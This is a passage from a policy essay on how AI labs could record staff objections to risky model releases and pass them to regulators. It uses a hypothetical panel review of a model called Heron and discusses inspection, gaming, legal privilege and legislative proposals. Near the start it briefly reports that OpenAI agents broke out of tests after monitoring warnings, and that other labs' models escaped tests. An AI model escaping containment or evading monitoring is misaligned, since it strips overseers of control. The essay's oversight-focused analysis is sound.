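The monitoring emails did lead to better questions. In August, Casar's group could ask only whether anyone had warned OpenAI. By October, it could specify that two employees had warned executives about monitoring and had received an answer about the release schedule, so a vague reply would be much easier to recognise.

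But the emails did not clearly lead to stronger action. The request for a briefing, the 23 questions, the Alabama subpoena and the requests to preserve documents all came before the emails became public. The main new step afterwards was another letter, prompted by the dismissals as well as the emails. In this case, overseers responded mainly to the breach. The emails might have made more difference if a regulator had received them in the spring, when it could still have asked OpenAI to improve its monitoring before the next test.

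Companies may respond differently from overseers. In 2026, outside security researchers also reported flaws to OpenAI and could demonstrate them. OpenAI first questioned the methods of one group, Hacktron, but later apologised and paid it $6,500. OpenAI didn't respond to another group's report until one of the group's analysts contacted people he knew at the company, which then fixed the flaw. A demonstration is hard to dismiss once the right person sees it, but the two employees had no equivalent proof because they were warning about something that hadn't happened yet.

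General warnings led to general questions. After the complaints of 2024, Grassley asked about employee agreements, and after *Pacing the Frontier* the discussion was about national and international rules. This was sensible, because worry among hundreds of employees is better evidence of an industry-wide problem than of a fault in one test. But there are too few cases to tell how much the response depended on a warning's detail rather than on its timing, the incident that followed, or the powers of the people who received it.

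### Disagreements that never surfaced

All these disagreements became public, so they are a poor guide to those that stayed private. The *Times* had a reason to look for warnings about monitoring because OpenAI's agents had already broken out. If the tests had gone well, the public would probably still not know about the two emails.

Judging staff warnings only by the ones that become public can be misleading, as a made-up example shows. Suppose staff at AI labs send executives 200 written warnings in a year, and serious incidents follow ten of them. Reporters later discover half of the warnings that came before an incident, but only 2% of the others. The public would then hear of about nine warnings, five of them followed by incidents. Staff would seem to be right more than half the time, although incidents followed only 5% of all their warnings.

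The public cases can also make managers look less willing to listen than they are, because objections that persuade them seldom become news.

Most of the public cases also come from OpenAI, but that doesn't establish that it has the most internal disagreement. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that models escaped from tests. In September, Rep. Greg Casar called Anthropic's answers about its own incidents insufficient too, according to his office's press release, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). No comparable emails from Anthropic's staff have become public, but that may only be because nobody leaked them.

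## Designing a record of disagreement that regulators can use

Legislators learned of the OpenAI monitoring emails from a newspaper because nobody had a duty to pass them on. To hear of such objections in time, a regulator would need a record that staff fill in honestly and a rule that part of it must go outside the lab. Nobody seems to have published a complete design for such a record. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) surveys the field's unsolved problems but leaves out recording and reporting to keep its scope manageable. Most of the parts already exist, though, and experience in other fields suggests the rest.

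### What goes into the record

| Part | What it is for | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed question | All reviewers answer the same thing | Inferred from FDA votes |
| A named panel | An overseer knows who could have objected | British nuclear licences |
| Private probabilities, given before discussion | Shows what each person thought independently | Inferred from the FDA's change to simultaneous voting |
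| Reasons, labelled as fact or acceptable risk | An outsider can judge the argument | NASA's joint memos and judges' dissents (the labels are inferred) |
| Evidence that would change the objector's mind | Gives the regulator something to test | Inferred, though OpenAI already lists conditions that would undermine its own decisions |
| Management's written reply | Shows whether anyone considered the objection | Nuclear Regulatory Commission practice and OpenAI's guidelines on training runs |
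| A timestamp that exposes later changes | Stops anyone rewriting the entry after an accident | Inferred, using a standard computing technique |

Reviewers asked "Is this model safe?" may each have a different attacker or level of danger in mind. A better question specifies the model, the safeguards, the attacker and the time available, so that a test could later show who was right. Whether to release the model should be a separate question, because reviewers can agree about a danger but disagree about whether to accept it.

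Reviewers should submit their estimates after reading the test results but before talking to each other. Probabilities show differences that votes can hide, since someone who puts the chance of failure at 2% and someone who puts it at 45% might both vote for release. A figure like 45% is also clearer than a phrase like "some concerns". But few people have much practice at giving such numbers, so a regulator shouldn't read much into the difference between 10% and 15%.

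Asking objectors what would change their minds also helps outside evaluators. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators working inside labs try to verify or disprove the developer's safety claims. If an objector has described a decisive test, evaluators can start with it.

To timestamp each entry, the lab can run it through a hash function, which turns a document into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma produces a different string, and the string doesn't reveal the text. The lab sends the string to the regulator the same day. If the regulator later asks for the entry, it can repeat the calculation and check that the two strings match. This check can't detect entries the lab never made, so the regulator also needs a way to look for missing ones.

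### When the lab has to report

The existing rules for clearing houses and nuclear sites cover only rejected advice, so they miss minority objections. A rule for AI labs could require a notice whenever:

- executives reject any of the panel's advice;
- a set number of reviewers object;
- a specialist in the disputed risk objects on factual grounds; or
- the company bypasses the panel, or changes its members or its question during a review.

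Only the trigger for rejected advice copies an existing rule. The others are inferences from the ways that disagreement has gone missing elsewhere.

The regulator's workload depends on how many objections trigger a notice. Suppose a regulator covers 100 releases a year, five of them dangerous, and every panel has seven reviewers who feel free to speak. As in the earlier calculations, each reviewer independently objects to 60% of dangerous releases and 15% of sound ones.

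| Objections needed | Notices a year | Dangerous releases reported, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 32 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 12 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 3.6 |

A regulator who doesn't know how freely a panel's reviewers record their objections should start with a low threshold and raise it later. A threshold of three written objections looks like a good compromise for these panels, but if fear led reviewers to write down only a fifth of their objections, it would catch just 4% of dangerous releases. A threshold of one would still catch 59%, with about 21 notices a year.

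The lab should send the notice within one working day of the decision and at least five working days before the release. It could release an urgent security fix immediately and report it the same day. The regulator's silence shouldn't count as approval, because the lab could then blame the regulator if the release went wrong.

The notice would describe the objectors' expertise but not name them. The full entry would stay at the lab, where the regulator could read it, and the regulator would look up names only to arrange interviews. The public would get yearly totals of decisions, objections and rejected advice. Publishing the Federal Reserve's transcripts seems to have made newcomers speak less, which is a good reason not to publish named objections.

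### A disputed release, from entry to response

Suppose a lab plans to release a model called Heron on 15 March. On 1 March the lab's seven reviewers estimate the chance that a skilled outside team, given two weeks, could use Heron to break into a realistic copy of a water company's control network. They also say whether the lab should release Heron on time.

| Reviewer | Expertise | Estimate | Release? | Main reason |
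|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cyber, ran the tests | 60% | No | Testing stopped after four days, while the success rate was still rising |
| B | Cyber, didn't run the tests | 40% | No | The practice network lacked the old equipment that real water companies use |
| C | Biology | 10% | No | Accepts the test results but thinks 10% is too high for a water supply |
| D | Safeguards | 10% | Yes | The filters stopped every known method of attack |
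| E | Model behaviour | 10% | Yes | Heron usually refused to continue |
| F | Policy | 5% | Yes | Rival models already offer similar help |
| G | Product security | 5% | Yes | The company can switch Heron off within an hour |

The average estimate is 20% and the median is 10%, but the two cyber specialists average 50%. F and G's reasons for accepting the risk are unrelated to whether an attack would succeed, so only D and E offer factual grounds for a low estimate.

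A and B write that they would drop their objections if a new team failed to break in after two weeks on a network with old equipment. C writes that no test would help, because the dispute is about how much risk the public should bear. The executives follow the majority and reply that the testing was shorter than they would have liked but will continue after release.

Nobody has overruled the panel, but under the broader rule the lab sends this notice on 2 March:

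> The panel voted four to three in favour of releasing Heron to all customers on 15 March, and management followed the majority. The panel's two cyber specialists objected on the facts, and the third objection was about how much risk is acceptable. Estimates of the chance of a successful attack ranged from 5% to 60%, with a median of 10%. A two-week attack by a new team on a network with old equipment would settle the factual dispute. Management replied that testing will continue after release.

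The regulator should have several possible responses, so that an objection can lead to a closer look without automatically stopping a release.

| Response | When to use it | What happens with Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Log the notice | Always | 2 March |
| Read the full entry and the test results | Specialists dispute the facts | On 3 March, engineers confirm that attacks were still becoming more successful on the fourth day |
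| Interview people on both sides | The documents don't settle the dispute | On 4 March, they speak to A, B and D separately |
| Have an evaluator repeat the disputed test | A test could settle it | The two-week test starts on 5 March |
| Seek a delay or a limited release | Serious harm could happen before the answer arrives | The regulator asks the lab to give Heron only to vetted customers until 19 March |

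If the evaluator's team breaks in, the lab has to strengthen the safeguards before a wider release. If the team fails, another team might still have succeeded. Suppose the test finds a real weakness 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a failed break-in, a regulator who started from the panel's average of 20% would put the chance of a weakness at about 5%. One who trusted the cyber specialists and started from 50% would put it at about 17% and might want a second test.

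C's objection needs a different response. The regulator can ask the board whether it knowingly accepted a 10% risk, and can tell legislators if the law sets no limit on that risk.

### Checking that the record is complete

In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) highlights the Anthropic chief executive's admission that, in the company's long risk reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A lab could also choose what to include in its record of dissent.

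An inspector should start from a list that the safety team didn't write, such as the company's public releases and its largest computing jobs. The inspector picks decisions at random, asks for the record's entries on them, and compares those entries with messages from the days before each decision. Private interviews should include testers as well as panel members.

Suppose a lab makes 40 such decisions a year and leaves an objection out of four entries. If the inspector chooses 20 entries at random, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of the four. If the inspector notices only half of the omissions in those entries, the chance of catching at least one is still 69%. That is probably enough to deter a company that would lose a great deal if it were caught.

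Evaluators working inside labs are well placed to do these checks. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys models and speak directly to employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and access to internal tools, but kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Redaction makes sense for technical secrets, but a count of missing objections reveals none, so the company shouldn't be able to remove it.

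OpenAI's pilot is less suited to finding missing objections. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee whose objection had gone missing would therefore have good reason not to contact them. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

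Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which assessors spend six weeks on site examining the company's alignment tests, which is too little time to follow a series of disputed releases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and its choice of assessors but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

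### How labs and reviewers could game it

The easiest way for panel members to keep a disagreement out of the record is to settle it in a call beforehand. No rule can stop colleagues from talking, but the lab can give them less time to agree privately by collecting estimates within a day of sending out the test results. Interviewers can also ask whether anyone discussed what to write. A panel whose members keep submitting nearly identical estimates deserves closer scrutiny.

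Managers could fill a review panel with agreeable people. Suppose a lab has 20 qualified reviewers and six of them are willing to challenge a release. Managers could choose a panel of seven that excludes all six, but a random draw would include at least one of them 96% of the time. The lab would still need to reserve seats for specialists in the risk under review. The regulator could approve the pool of reviewers, much as Britain's nuclear regulator approves safety committees' terms of reference.

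A manager can also soften an objection by editing it. For example, the manager might change "I expect these safeguards to fail" to "some residual risk remains", and the objector might accept the change because they have to keep working together. Only the author should be able to edit an entry, and management's view should go in a separate section. A numerical estimate, such as a 60% chance that the safeguards fail, is also hard to soften without changing the number, and the timestamp would reveal that change.

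Some reviewers will object to everything so that nobody can blame them later. An overseer can discourage this by scoring all of a reviewer's estimates, including those for releases that went well. A common method squares the difference between the estimate and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the weakness was real and 0 if it wasn't, so lower scores are better. If 5% of releases have a serious weakness, a reviewer who writes 30% every time averages 0.11, while one who writes 5% every time averages about 0.05.

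Scoring reviewers' estimates also discourages strategic dissent, where a reviewer exaggerates a danger to force a delay. Someone who believes the chance is 20% but writes 60% doubles their expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.32, and a higher score is worse. That won't deter a person who cares more about stopping the release than about their reputation. It therefore helps if an objection leads to a test instead of an automatic delay. The company shouldn't tie pay to the scores, because luck has a large effect on them over a few years.

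Regulators can also make the record less reliable by punishing candour. They shouldn't impose a penalty just because someone objected, but they should penalise hiding an objection. They should order tests on some releases that drew no objections, which would make retaliation harder because managers couldn't assume that a test meant someone on the panel had objected.

### Lawsuits, secrets and staff

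A company's lawyers may not want objections written down, but leaving them unrecorded is also a legal risk. A former employee can testify about an objection, and the company will then have no record of taking it seriously. A record showing that the company tested the objection and gave a reasoned reply could help its defence. Because such records are most useful to companies that respond well to objections, a voluntary scheme would probably attract those companies rather than the ones regulators should worry about.

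Lawyers could also try to make the record privileged. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). A lab might invite a lawyer to every panel meeting and claim that reviewers' comments were part of a request for legal advice. Lawmakers could make that claim much harder to defend by requiring the record for safety purposes.

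Companies fear that if they show a privileged document to a regulator, people suing them will be able to demand it. Most US courts do treat such a disclosure as giving up the privilege. Congress made an exception for banks, which can give privileged documents to their supervisors and still withhold them from others. It could extend that exception to AI labs.

A 2005 US law on hospitals offers a possible compromise on lawsuits. People suing a hospital generally can't obtain the safety analyses it sends to approved organisations, but they can still obtain the patient's medical records. A similar rule for AI would keep reviewers' estimates and comments out of private lawsuits while leaving the test results available. But an injured person might then be unable to prove that the company had ignored a warning. It would be fairer if a company lost this protection whenever it failed to send a required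 notice.

Trade secrets are easier to handle, because the Heron notice contains nothing a competitor could use to build a model. The full entry is more sensitive, since it describes a weakness that attackers might still be able to exploit. Keeping it at the lab avoids creating a single government database of ways to attack several companies' models.

The workload also looks manageable. Reviewing 12 notices a year at five working days each and 100 sampled entries at two days each would take about 260 working days, or a little more than one full-time engineer. Repeating disputed tests would take much more work. Hiring someone who can tell whether A's complaint about the four-day test is right would be harder, because the labs pay such people far more than a government does. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting California's SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) treat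 the triage of incident information as one of the choices that will shape how the state manages risk for years. The engineers who do that triage could also sort notices of dissent.

### Current proposals and their critics

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the November essay by Anthropic's chief executive, turns the case for evaluators inside labs into a proposal for federal law. Amodei sets out five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and control of the industry's overall pace.

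*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) gives the details most relevant to dissent. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or deployed one internally. Evaluators would get "roughly employee-like access" to safety practices, and companies would share key sensitive information with evaluators, regulators or both. The government could block a dangerous release or training run through a defined administrative process.

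None of the five principles requires disagreement to be recorded, but the plan has obvious places for such a requirement. A law could require every risk assessment to include the reviewers' estimates and give evaluators the right to read them. Otherwise, an evaluator might read an agreed assessment of Heron and never learn that both cyber specialists had objected.

Anthropic's earlier draft bill, which leaked in October, shows why the reporting threshold matters. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of certain kinds would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing an assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An evaluator who heard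 about the split over Heron might have nothing to report, because a disputed chance that an attack would work would probably not count as an imminent risk.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates said the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised revisions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubted that the bill was better than nothing, given how much state law it would override. That concern also applies to dissent, because if a federal law displaced state whistleblower rules without replacing them, fewer objectors would have a protected way to reach a regulator.

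The draft would also let labs pay their evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who hopes to renew a contract may still be reluctant to report that a client hid objections. When Anthropic agreed to pay Accenture, it said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

OpenAI also supports mandatory federal rules. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) calls for common testing, independent assessment and incident reporting, limited to the few well-resourced labs building the most capable systems. The company backed a California bill to designate qualified assessors and another to set independence rules for AI auditors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants time to fix the problems assessors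 find before they publish them, but this waiting period shouldn't delay a notice to a regulator.

Whistleblower advocates have less trust in anything the companies run. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) argues that, under voluntary rules, a lab shares what it wants and hides the rest. The article responds to a White House accord in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Two days after OpenAI's president signed it, the company dismissed the three safety researchers.

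Sayidali and colleagues describe another OpenAI safety executive, whom the company dismissed in January within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. A timestamped objection could have proved what she said and when, but not why the company dismissed her. The record therefore can't replace legal protection, which reviewers would need for the objection itself, even if it wasn't evidence of a "substantial" danger. The wording of the law would also determine who is protected. Late amendments to California's law narrowed that group, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

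Opponents of regulation suspect the labs' motives. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios predicted in June that Amodei's ideas would revive accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says his proposals have had a chilly reception outside the company. A duty to record dissent would be a poor way to shut out competitors if it covered only frontier developers, since it would take each reviewer only a few hours. Delay is a more serious objection. Five working days is a long time if a rival has just released a comparable model, and officials could use a split panel as an excuse to obstruct a company they disliked. Published deadlines for each response and a right of appeal would limit both risks.

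Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Senate Democrats say AI will be a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything Democrats passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might now cooperate on safety. If Congress stalls, the states are a more likely place to start, since SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

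### Testing whether dissent predicts trouble

Nobody yet knows whether objections at AI labs predict serious problems better than the labs' own test results. A pilot could test this before lawmakers make the record compulsory. Several labs would collect private estimates for every major release over two years and deposit them with an independent research group. The researchers would fix the question, the outcomes and the analysis in advance.

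FDA reviewers' doubts led to early warnings, which may have prevented later ones. To avoid the same problem in the pilot, labs should keep a copy of each model and its safeguards exactly as the panel saw them. An outside team would spend two weeks attacking every copy, including those of models the lab delayed, without knowing who had objected.

These attacks would also produce answers much faster than waiting for accidents. Suppose 30 of 100 releases draw at least two objections, and the outside team defeats the safeguards in 45% of those and 17% of the rest. A study of that size would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. If the researchers instead counted real incidents, and these followed 10% of the disputed releases and 3% of the others, they would need more than 500 releases for the same chance. If five labs each made 20 releases a year, the pilot could finish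 the attacks in about a year, while the study of incidents would take more than five. Real incidents should still count, because a capable attacker may never target safeguards that fail in a test.

The researchers would then compare releases with similar test scores but different levels of dissent. If dissent predicted failure only because reviewers objected to models with bad scores, a regulator could read the scores and skip the objections. This comparison would need more releases than one that ignored test scores.

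A second experiment could measure how much panel members hold back when a regulator can see their objections, which neither the Federal Reserve nor the FDA studies tested. The labs would tell a random half of their panels that a regulator could read the estimates, and the other half that only the researchers could. If the first group gave lower estimates or raised fewer objections, the difference would show how much information the regulator was losing. The researchers would need permission to break confidentiality if an entry described an urgent danger.

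The participants should also agree in advance on what would count as failure. If, after 200 releases, reviewers' estimates have provided no useful information beyond the test scores, the regulator should drop the triggers based on objections and spend the money on longer tests.
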